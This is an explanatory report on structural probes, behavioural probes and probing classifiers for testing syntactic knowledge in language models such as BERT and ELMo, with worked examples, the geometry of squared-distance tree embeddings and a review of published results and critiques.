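# Structural probes, behavioural probes and probing classifiers: which tasks each can test in a language model

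## What a language model computes and three ways to test what it knows

A probe tests whether a language model carries information about a chosen property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or which word in a sentence depends on which. Researchers in natural language processing built early versions around 2015 to find out what neural networks learn about grammar from plain text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of AI models, counts probes among the most widely used tools in that field.

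Large language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, but Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that pattern matching over a vast amount of training text could in principle explain this without any deeper competence in syntax. Researchers use probes to get more specific evidence of what a model has learned. With a structural probe, they look for a sentence's grammatical structure in the model's internal vectors. With a behavioural probe, they examine only the model's inputs and outputs. A probing classifier is a small separate model that they train to predict a label from those vectors.

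### Tokens, layers and probabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but some are parts of words. In Millière's example, the tokenizer of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, cuts "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer, which *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) describes for newcomers. The model first uses a look-up table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention compares a token's vector with those of other tokens and mixes in information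 from them, so "bear" gets a different vector in a sentence about a zoo than in one about costs. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer.

The smaller standard version of BERT, a Google model that appears often in research on probes, has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. A sentence of four one-token words therefore produces 48 vectors, or 36,864 numbers, not counting the marker tokens that BERT adds. None of these numbers is labelled with a meaning. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax and neural language models, calls such representations "wholly uninterpretable" to a human, so learning anything from them requires another tool.

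After the last layer, the model turns its vectors into probabilities for tokens, and which tokens it predicts depends on its design. A decoder, such as a GPT model, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Its predictions start out no better than chance. After each one, the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the network to reduce the error. An encoder, such as BERT, uses the tokens on both sides. Its training procedure masks some tokens, and the model assigns probabilities to the candidates for each masked position.

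A decoder also gives a probability to a whole sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

BERT gives no such product, because it predicts each token from the context on both sides. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, describes a common substitute, which is to mask each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens, but warns against comparing that sum directly with a decoder's score. The direction of reading also affects the vectors. In a decoder, the representation of a sentence's first word cannot depend on any later word, at any layer, while in BERT it can depend on all of them.

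BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards, but much of the evidence on probes concerns it. López-Otal and colleagues reviewed 160 papers from 2018 to October 2024 that looked inside language models for linguistic knowledge. Of these, 122 studied BERT or its single-language variants, and very few studied decoders. This is partly because tests of representations require access to a model's internals, which the owners of many large models do not give, and because larger models take more computation to test.

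### Dependency trees and linguistic annotation

A dependency tree is one of several ways linguists represent the structure of a sentence. It consists only of links between words, each running from a head, the organising word, to a dependent that modifies or completes it. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give three conditions for such a tree: exactly one word, the root, has no head; every other word has exactly one head; and exactly one path leads from the root to each word.

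In the sentence "Dogs near Rex bark", the root is "bark". "Dogs" depends on "bark" as its subject, "Rex" depends on "Dogs" because it helps to say which dogs, and "near" depends on "Rex". Attaching "near" to "Rex" follows the convention of Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates grammar in more than 100 languages. This may look backwards to anyone who learned at school that a preposition governs its noun. Jurafsky and Martin analyse "flight through Denver" in the same way, attaching "Denver" to "flight" and "through" to "Denver".

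The tree for the example is a chain that links bark to Dogs, Dogs to Rex, and Rex to near. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It differs from their distance in the sentence for all but one pair.

| Pair of words | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, near | 1 | 2 |
| Dogs, Rex | 2 | 1 |
| Dogs, bark | 3 | 1 |
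| near, Rex | 1 | 1 |
| near, bark | 2 | 3 |
| Rex, bark | 1 | 2 |

"Rex" is next to the verb but is further from it in the tree than "Dogs", the first word of the sentence. The sentence is a useful test because using word order alone would give the wrong subject.

Trees like this one come from annotation, the work of adding linguistic labels to text. A treebank is a collection of sentences with their trees, and Universal Dependencies has almost 200 treebanks. Annotators either draw the trees themselves or correct the output of an automatic parser. It takes less work to have a program convert an older treebank that uses a different kind of tree. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the most widely used English dependency treebanks were made this way, and the conversion gets sentences wrong when their links should cross.

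The "correct" tree that researchers check a model against is partly a matter of convention. Applied Language Technology's course page *Universal Dependencies* describes the scheme as a compromise between several aims, including analysing each language reasonably well and letting human annotators work quickly and consistently. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes "near" the head of "Rex", which puts "Rex" three links from "bark" instead of two.

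Annotators also record simpler facts about single words, which don't require a tree. In the example, they would mark "Dogs" as a plural noun and "Rex" as a singular proper noun.

### Three tests of one sentence

A researcher applies a structural probe by looking for a single linear map, the same for all sentences, that makes squared distances between word vectors approximate distances in the tree. For "Dogs near Rex bark", the researcher checks whether the mapped vectors for "Dogs" and "bark" are close together and those for "near" and "bark" are far apart, as in the last column of the table.

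In a behavioural probe, the researcher gives the model "Dogs near Rex" and compares the probabilities of "bark" and "barks" as the next word. The model passes if "bark" is more probable than "barks", even if another word is more probable than both.

A researcher trains a probing classifier on many nouns labelled "singular" or "plural". The classifier learns to predict each noun's label from its vector, while the language model stays fixed. In the example, the researcher then checks whether the classifier outputs "plural" for the vector for "Dogs".

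All three tests concern grammar, and two concern number in particular, but a model could pass one and fail another. For example, even if a classifier can tell from the model's vector for "Dogs" that the word is plural, the model may not prefer "bark" to "barks" four words into the sentence, when a singular noun comes between the subject and the verb.

### Competing uses of "structural" and "behavioural"

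Researchers do not use the names of these tests consistently, and "structural" causes most of the confusion. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses the word to refer to the syntax tree. Other researchers use it to refer to the structure of the model's representations, whatever property they are testing for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "structural probing" for training any auxiliary classifier on a model's vectors. Its example is a classifier that predicts the part of speech of each word in "The cat meows for dinner", which does not involve a syntax tree.

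Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions*, also contrast "structural" analysis with "behavioural" analysis and count classifiers as structural. Their classifiers used a model's vectors to predict, for example, whether a button was at the top or bottom of a phone screen. This broader usage dates back to at least 2020, when Belinkov's tutorial *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* used the phrase "structural analyses using probing classifiers". Another tutorial, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (2021), gives "structural analysis" as another name for the analysis of representations in general. Here, "structural probe" has Hewitt and Manning's narrower meaning, and a model that predicts parts of speech or screen positions from vectors is called a probing classifier.

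The meaning of "behavioural probe" has also shifted, mostly in recent work. This report uses the older sense, a test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, usually by comparing the probabilities of competing strings. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses the term for 3,200 written scenarios in which a model has to choose, advise or act, for example by either imposing a system of categories at once or working from a loose arrangement. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses it for data labelled for some behaviour, which the paper analyses in the model's representation space, so the test is not behavioural in the older sense.

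Li's thesis divides probes into behavioural ones, which treat the model as a black box, and representational ones, which assume full access to its internals. It classes the structural probe as representational. Probing classifiers also belong in that group. Li sees behavioural probes as having the advantage that they assume nothing about a model's architecture, so they are likely to remain usable when architectures change. Hewitt makes nearly the same distinction in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about his probe. He calls a study "observational" if it evaluates a model on the task it was trained for, and "constructive" if it specifies how the model might encode a property and then, usually, fits a probe to labelled data.

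Some researchers add causal probing as a further category. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes diagnostic probing, which uses classifiers, behavioural probing, and causal probing, which alters a model's vectors and measures the effect on its predictions. Millière makes the same division under slightly different names. López-Otal and colleagues reserve "probing" for external classifiers, but warn that much of the literature uses the term more loosely. Interventions are important for interpreting probes, but they are used with one of the other tests because a researcher must first have a property to remove and a behaviour to observe.

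### What each test requires

A structural probe has to be trained on sentences that people have already parsed. Hewitt and Manning chose the map that brought the distances between word vectors as close as possible to the distances between words in the parsed trees. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) also trained a separate map for each layer on an English treebank, then applied the maps to new sentences without further fitting. Because the treebank annotates whole words, the paper had to average the token vectors of any word that the tokenizer had split.

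Structural probes and probing classifiers therefore both learn from annotations, which gives *Understanding AI from the Inside* some reason to cite Hewitt and Manning in its account of probing classifiers. But a classifier's target is a category, such as "plural" for the vector of "Dogs", while the structural probe's target is a set of numbers, one for each pair of words, that must fit together as distances in one tree. In the example, these are the six numbers in the table's last column. As *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) explains, the names of the relations play no part in training, and the tree that the probe recovers has neither labels nor directions, so the distances alone don't show that "Dogs" is a subject or that "bark" is the root.

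This suggests that the three methods suit different tasks. A structural probe needs a task whose right answers behave like distances in a tree. A behavioural probe needs a property that makes one string more acceptable than another, as a plural subject makes "bark" more acceptable than "barks". A probing classifier needs only labels that each correspond to a definite vector in the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents "Rex" as an animal rather than a person. This fact is not a distance, so it doesn't suit a structural probe. No word form in "Dogs near Rex bark" depends on it, so a behavioural probe would need another sentence in which the difference shows. A classifier would need only a list of names in context, each labelled "animal" or "person".

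One reason for caution about the claim is that "only labels" may be a lot to require. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers must define the property in advance, which ties them to existing annotated datasets, and that these often cover only English and a limited range of properties.

The other question is what a good score proves. According to Hewitt's post, a constructive study establishes whether a model encodes a property in a form that the chosen probe can extract, which is less than showing that the model has learned it. Lasri and colleagues add that a classifier may pick up a "spurious encoding", information that is present in the vectors but that the model does not use for its predictions. A behavioural probe largely avoids this objection because the model performs the task itself, but it does not show which parts of the model are responsible. Probing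 classifiers may therefore be able to test a wide range of tasks partly because they are held to a weaker standard of evidence.

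## The structural probe and the evidence for it

The structural probe is the most specific of the three tests because it checks one exact hypothesis about how a model's word vectors are arranged. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network trained to parse sentences from the same vectors to get more links right than their probe, but they were asking the narrower question of whether the probe's distances match those in the parse tree for every pair of words, including pairs that are not directly linked.

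### From word vectors to a tree

To train a structural probe, a researcher runs the sentences of a treebank through a language model, which stays fixed, and saves one vector for each word from one layer. These vectors carry a lot of information that has nothing to do with syntax, so the raw distances between them are a poor guide to the tree. The probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each vector to a new one. It can shrink the irrelevant directions and stretch the useful ones. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, the squared distance between them after the mapping is

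$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, applies the map, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. A map from BERT's 768 numbers to 64 has 49,152 entries, which are the only numbers the researcher trains.

Training adjusts $B$ to bring the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in the treebank:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\right|$$

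Here $d_{T_\ell}$ is the distance in the annotated tree of sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in the sentence. In "Dogs near Rex bark", the tree distance between "near" and "bark" is 3, so a predicted value of 2.4 adds 0.6 to the error. Dividing by the square of the sentence length, which is the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating. The researcher then tests the matrix on sentences not used in training.

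If the predicted distances were perfect, recovering the tree would be easy, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. In practice the distances are only approximate, so the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree. Of all the trees that connect every word in the sentence, this is the one whose links have the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless the link would close a loop. Suppose the predictions for the example are:

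| Pair of words | Links apart in the tree | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| near, Rex | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dogs, bark | 1 | 1.1 |
| Dogs, Rex | 1 | 1.3 |
| Rex, bark | 2 | 1.9 |
| Dogs, near | 2 | 2.2 |
| near, bark | 3 | 2.6 |

The procedure links the first three pairs in the table and stops, since every word is now connected. The resulting tree is correct, although every prediction was slightly off.

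To give the links in this tree a direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the example, "bark" has depth 0, "Dogs" 1, "Rex" 2 and "near" 3. The shallowest word is the root, and in each link the deeper word is the dependent. Later extensions of the probe also add labels such as "subject".

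Hewitt and Manning scored the distance probe in two ways. The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the percentage of annotated links that also appear in the recovered tree, ignoring punctuation. If a probe linked "bark" to "Rex" instead of "Dogs" and got the other two links right, it would score 67% on the example. The distance Spearman correlation, or DSpr., measures how well the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the true ones, with 1 meaning that the order is always right. Hewitt and Manning computed it for each word's distances to the rest of its sentence, averaged the results over sentences of the same length, and then averaged over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

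UUAS depends on whether linked words are close enough together for the spanning tree to connect them. DSpr. also depends on word pairs several links apart.

### Why squared distance works

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance fitted the trees better than plain distance, but left open why. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues showed mathematically that squared distance can match any tree, whereas plain distance cannot match a tree that branches.

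Adding a word to the example, to make "Big dogs near Rex bark", shows the problem with plain distance. "Dogs" now has three neighbours in the tree, "big", "Rex" and "bark", each one link from "dogs" and two links from the other two. If "big" and "bark" are 2 apart and "dogs" is 1 from both, "dogs" must lie exactly halfway along the straight line between them. By the same reasoning, "dogs" must lie halfway between "Rex" and "bark". "Big" and "Rex" would then have to be at the same point, directly opposite "bark", but they are supposed to be 2 apart. The original four-word sentence avoids the problem only because its tree is a chain, which fits on a straight line.

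For squared distance, Coenen and colleagues gave an explicit recipe. Put the root at the origin. Give every link its own direction, perpendicular to the directions of all the other links, and a length of 1. Then place each word one step from its head along the link between them:

$$f(\text{root})=0,\qquad f(w)=f(\text{head of }w)+e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the unit vector for the link between $w$ and its head. Google PAIR, a research group at Google that published a companion note, describes the same thing as walking from a word back to the root and adding up the vectors of the links on the way. For "Dogs near Rex bark" there are three links, so three coordinates are enough:

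| Word | Links on the way to the root | Position | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Dogs | Dogs–bark | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Rex | Rex–Dogs, Dogs–bark | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| near | near–Rex, Rex–Dogs, Dogs–bark | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The difference between "near" and "bark" is (1, 1, 1), so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the tree distance. The difference between "near" and "Dogs" is (0, 1, 1), which gives 2. The link between "Dogs" and "bark" drops out because both positions include it, leaving only the path between the two words. The other four pairs work the same way. In general, a path of $m$ links is a walk of $m$ perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is $m$. The last column also matches the depths of the words, so this arrangement would satisfy both of Hewitt and Manning's hypotheses.

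A tree of $n$ words has $n-1$ links. Every exact arrangement of the tree has the same shape, apart from being turned, shifted or reflected, and in that shape each link is perpendicular to all the others. An exact fit therefore needs $n-1$ dimensions, so a map to 64 dimensions could exactly fit a sentence of up to 65 words. Hewitt and Manning found that allowing more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the recovered trees for either ELMo or BERT. This is consistent with the geometry but doesn't follow from it, because the same matrix has to work for thousands of sentences.

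Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a neural network could give every link its own nearly perpendicular direction by choosing directions at random. Coenen and colleagues showed that placing each word a random step of about unit length from its head gives approximately the right squared distances. A network could produce this layout using only local information about which word depends on which. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it is not evidence that any network uses such a layout.

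They also considered other powers of the distance. For any power below 2, some tree has no exact fit, because a head can have more dependents than can be placed at the required distances from it and from each other. For powers above 2, an exact fit always exists, but they knew of no simple way to describe its shape.

BERT matches the ideal only roughly. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's map to layer 16 of BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and measured the squared distance between syntactically linked words. In an exact match this distance would always be 1, but the averages for different types of link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, and prepositions were often unexpectedly close to words they related to. Google PAIR's note suggests that the variation could come from something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence, or that BERT's representation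 of syntax could give links different weights.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* has more recent evidence that some of the variation is systematic. It compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all of them, the subject of the last verb is one link from that verb. Yet at most layers in each of 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the probe's distance between the two words was shortest in "he ate", longer in "him eat" and longest in "him to eat". The extra word "to" might explain why the distance was longest in "him to eat", but not why it differed between "he ate" and "him eat", because the two words are adjacent in both.

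The paper explains this with Noam Chomsky's theory that a sentence is built in units called phases, with "he ate" inside a completed phase. To rule out surface differences between the questions as the cause, the paper replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb with that of another verb, without changing the last words. The distances moved in the directions the theory predicts in only 8 of the 13 models, so the explanation is open to some doubt. The basic result still suggests that a map trained only on tree distances also picks up other differences between sentences.

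### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested two models from 2018, BERT and ELMo. ELMo has an older recurrent design that processes a sentence one word at a time. They used newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, with their trees converted to the Stanford Dependencies annotation scheme. They compared the models with four baselines that could not have learned to parse. One linked each word to the next. The other three used, respectively, ELMo's word vectors before the model had added any context, an average of those vectors weighted towards nearby words, and the output of a recurrent layer with random weights.

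| Source of the tree | Correct links (UUAS) | Order of distances (DSpr.) | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
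| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Nearly half the links in these English sentences are between neighbouring words, so a score of 50% is not evidence that a model represents syntax. The random recurrent layer is a better baseline because it is as large as ELMo's but untrained. It scored 11 points higher than the chain, which links each word to the next, mostly through simple departures from that pattern. ELMo scored a further 17 points higher, which is the best estimate in the table of what training on text contributed. The table has no untrained version of BERT, so the contribution of training is harder to judge for that model.

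These results were surprising in 2019 because neither model had received a tree as input. Later work found similar scores in other models, with little sign that larger ones do better. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports a best UUAS of 81.5% for BERT-base, 77.6% for GPT-2 and 78.3% for GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained structural probes on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The scores usually peaked in the middle layers. Most layers of the largest T5 model they tested, an encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters, scored poorly, but the best one exceeded 70%, so testing only one layer could easily miss it. They also found that a model's probe score did not predict its accuracy on minimal pairs, the sentence pairs that many behavioural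 probes use.

Any trained probe might learn to parse by itself, using the vectors only to identify the words. The low score for ELMo's vectors without context is strong evidence against this. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports a best UUAS of 9.3% for an even more extreme case, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order.

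This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't separate syntax from word order. Simply linking each word to the next would have scored far more than 9.3%, so the probe evidently could not recover even word positions from this model's vectors. The difference between 9.3% and 81.5% therefore includes everything that depends on knowing word order, and grammar is only part of that.

### A parser with the same parameters

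A high UUAS does not confirm that the vectors reproduce tree distances, because a probe can score well on links without getting the other distances right. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, made this clear by training a matrix of the same kind with a different loss. They borrowed the loss from a type of dependency parser that dates from 2005, the structured perceptron. For a sentence with annotated tree $t$, it is

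$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

The first sum is the total length of the annotated links under the current matrix, and the second is the total for the minimum spanning tree. The loss is zero when the two trees are the same. For "Dogs near Rex bark", the parser's loss is zero when the three annotated links are the shortest way of connecting the words, whether the distance between "near" and "bark" is 3 or 300. The structural probe's error, by contrast, increases whenever that distance differs from 3.

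They compared the structural probe with the parser on multilingual BERT in nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher DSpr. in all nine. When they recalculated DSpr. using distances in the trees that each method had recovered, the difference almost disappeared, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

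Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that a probe does not need a special design, and that a simple parser is the better tool for finding syntax. They tentatively preferred UUAS because it is established and well understood, and argued that anyone who introduces a new measure should have to justify it. One of their reviewers objected that the parser's loss already assumes a tree, so the parser cannot show whether trees arose in the model on their own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe also learns from annotated trees, converted to tables of distances.

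The reply is fair, since neither method discovers trees without being given some, but the two losses still test different claims. The parser is better for finding out how many links a linear map can recover, and the structural probe underestimates that number. The parser's higher UUAS doesn't test Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis about the whole layout, because vectors that only sort pairs of words into close and distant could also produce it. DSpr. is more relevant to that hypothesis. Many later papers report only UUAS, which makes it hard to tell how far their results support the hypothesis.

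The absolute scores here can't be compared with those from 2019, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues used different treebanks, kept at most 12,000 sentences per language and took all their vectors from the last layer. Scores usually peak nearer the middle layers.

### Nonsense sentences

Even a correct tree may not come from syntax alone, because in ordinary text meaning is also a good guide to which words belong together. A reader who saw "dogs", "bark" and "cabinet" in any order could guess that the dogs are barking. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed most of this help. They replaced many of the words in an English treebank's test sentences with invented ones that looked like English and had the right grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". One of the new sentences contains "I povicated your briticists very much".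 The trees stayed the same, so if a probe trained on normal sentences had learned to extract only syntax, it should have done as well on the nonsense.

They tested large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with the two kinds of probe from the earlier comparison, scoring each probe on the measure that suited it. Every score fell. With the perceptron, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with word positions.

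For the structural probe they reported DSpr., and here the simple baselines came much closer to the models. One baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most frequent links between word positions in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a baseline that linked each word to the next.

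Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. They had trained their probes on normal text, where cues from meaning help a probe, so the probes may be at fault. A fairer test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words for that. Invented words may also disrupt the models themselves, because the words are absent from their training data and get split into odd fragments. The experiment does show that a probe's score on normal text reflects both syntax and meaning, and that the part due to syntax may be much smaller than the full score.

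They also raised a problem that better data would not solve. A sentence of $n$ words has only $n^{n-2}$ possible trees without labels or directions, which is 16 for "Dogs near Rex bark" and 125 for a five-word sentence. Some of these trees are far more common than others, as the success of the fixed trees shows, so a probe can gain a lot from learning which shapes are likely. When they also count directions and the 36 relation labels, a five-word sentence has more than a billion possible trees, and guessing helps much less.

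### Word distance, depth and the type of link

An average over a whole treebank also doesn't show which links a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and looked at links one by one. They used the structural probe and an extension called the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and label of each link. They used ordinary sentences and also generated 80,000 artificial ones in which they could vary one property at a time.

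Accuracy fell as the two linked words got further apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, the probes did no better than the model's raw vectors without any map. To separate the effect of distance from that of the number of nouns, the researchers put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". When the subject and verb were three words apart, accuracy on the link between them was already about 40 percentage points lower.

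In sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") than on the outer ones. The innermost pair is the deepest in the tree, but its words are next to each other, so the distance between words seems to matter more than depth.

Surprisal had almost no effect. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this to mean that probes should generalise better to meaningless sentences than to long or deeply nested ones. The Jabberwocky results give reason to doubt the claim about meaningless sentences. An invented word has at most an ending to indicate its grammatical role, while an unexpected English word still has a meaning and a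 familiar role.

The most problematic result for the probe comes from sentences that people find easy, those with one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "Dogs near Rex bark". The polar probe tended to link the verb both to its subject and to the attractor, the noun just before the verb, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. In the example, it would link "bark" to both "Dogs" and "Rex". It would then have to omit the link between "Dogs" and "Rex", because a tree cannot contain a loop.

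The errors were more common when the attractor and subject were both singular or both plural. The probe would therefore be more likely to make an error on "Dogs near cats bark" than on "Dogs near Rex bark", in which only "Dogs" agrees with the verb. Ungrammatical verb forms also led to more errors. This suggests that the links the probe predicts depend partly on agreement between noun and verb.

In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt had been more optimistic about attractors. He tested a probe on BERT-large with four sentences that had increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together, even though it got parts of the trees wrong, and an ungrammatical verb made little difference. But he presented this as an illustration and left a full study to others, so these four sentences don't outweigh results from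 thousands.

The choice of model may also explain some of the disagreement, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem less severe in BERT-large than in the decoders. A decoder's vector for "Dogs" cannot depend on later words, so only the vector for "bark" can carry information about which noun is the subject.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* breaks the score down by type of link. Across 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank, some of the best scores were for fixed expressions such as "as well as" and for the auxiliary verb in passives. Some of the worst were for links between whole clauses, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". The frequency of a relation in the training data did not explain the difference. The data had 6,210 links to adverbial clauses like this one, not far below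 the 7,448 links to passive auxiliaries. But the adverbial clauses were much further from their heads. The most distant tenth were about 17 or more words away, compared with 2 or more for the auxiliaries.

The paper then predicted the score of each relation from three quantities: the average distance between the two words (on a logarithmic scale), how much that distance varied, and how diverse the heads were in meaning. Together these accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base. Greater distance and more diverse heads both lowered the score. The effects had the same directions in four other models, including GPT-J. The diversity of the dependents, when added, had no similarly clear effect.

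The effect of diverse heads is the new part of this result, and it bears on the claim that models represent syntax. In an annotated tree, a link has a length of 1 whatever the two words mean. If a model's vectors reproduced the tree in the same abstract way, a relation that can attach to almost any verb should be as easy to recover as one that attaches to a handful of similar words. The relations with more diverse heads were harder to recover, which the paper treats as a measure of the limits of abstraction in these models. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 42 relations and one probe trained for each layer.

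A probe can also recover a relation well when its links are long under the map. Coenen and colleagues found that passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions were among the longest links in BERT-large, with an average squared distance of about 2.5, yet these are the relations that a probe on BERT-base recovered best. The spanning tree includes a link if it is shorter than its competitors, even if its length is not 1. This is another case in which UUAS can be high while the geometry is some way from the ideal.

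None of these studies shows whether the errors come from the models or from the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes. Most links in the training data are between neighbouring words, which may bias the probe's linear map towards short distances. Syntax may lie along a curved surface in the vector space, which any linear map would distort. The models may also represent some structures poorly. They suggest training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep links. If accuracy on those links then rose on new sentences, the original training data would be at least part of the cause. If it stayed low, the remaining explanations would be a curved representation or a gap in what the model encodes, and a linear probe could not distinguish between them.

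## Which tasks a structural probe can fit

Even a perfect structural probe can only fit tasks that meet three conditions. The correct answers must be numbers, one for each pair of words or, in the depth version, one for each word. Some arrangement of points must have squared straight-line distances equal to those numbers. Finally, a researcher must be able to reconstruct the structure from the numbers.

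Dependency trees without labels or directions meet all three conditions. Each pair of words has a distance in the tree, and arranging the words so that the links between them are perpendicular reproduces these distances exactly. Hall Maudslay and colleagues proved that each table of tree distances corresponds to exactly one tree. They also noted that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree, because a minimum spanning tree depends only on which pairs are closer than others.

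Many related tasks do not meet the requirement for numbers. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) studied four syntactic tasks but used the structural probe only to reconstruct the tree. The other three tasks were to predict the part of speech of each word, the root of the sentence and the depth of the whole tree.

### Direction and labels

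The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it can't show which word is the head. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, illustrate this with "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. A perfect structural probe would give the same distances for both sentences, so its output wouldn't show who is chasing whom.

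Hewitt and Manning's depth map identifies "chases" as the head of both nouns, but it can't distinguish the subject from the object because both nouns have depth 1.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the distance and depth maps to get directed trees. The method, later known as DirProbe, takes the shallowest word as the root, rules out any link from a deeper head to a shallower dependent, and finds the best tree from the remaining links.

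Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, found a simpler way that also adds labels. Once the root of a tree is known, every link has to point away from it, so the depths of the other words are unnecessary. Their probe, DepProbe, has a distance map $B$ and a second matrix $L$, which turns each word's vector into probabilities for the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies:

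$$p(r_i=k)=\mathrm{softmax}(Lh_i)_k$$

One of the relations is "root". In "Dogs near Rex bark", DepProbe would start the tree with the word that has the highest probability of being the root, ideally "bark". It would then repeatedly attach the remaining word closest to any word already in the tree, joining "Dogs" to "bark", "Rex" to "Dogs" and "near" to "Rex". Each new word would get its most probable relation other than "root", such as "subject" for "Dogs".

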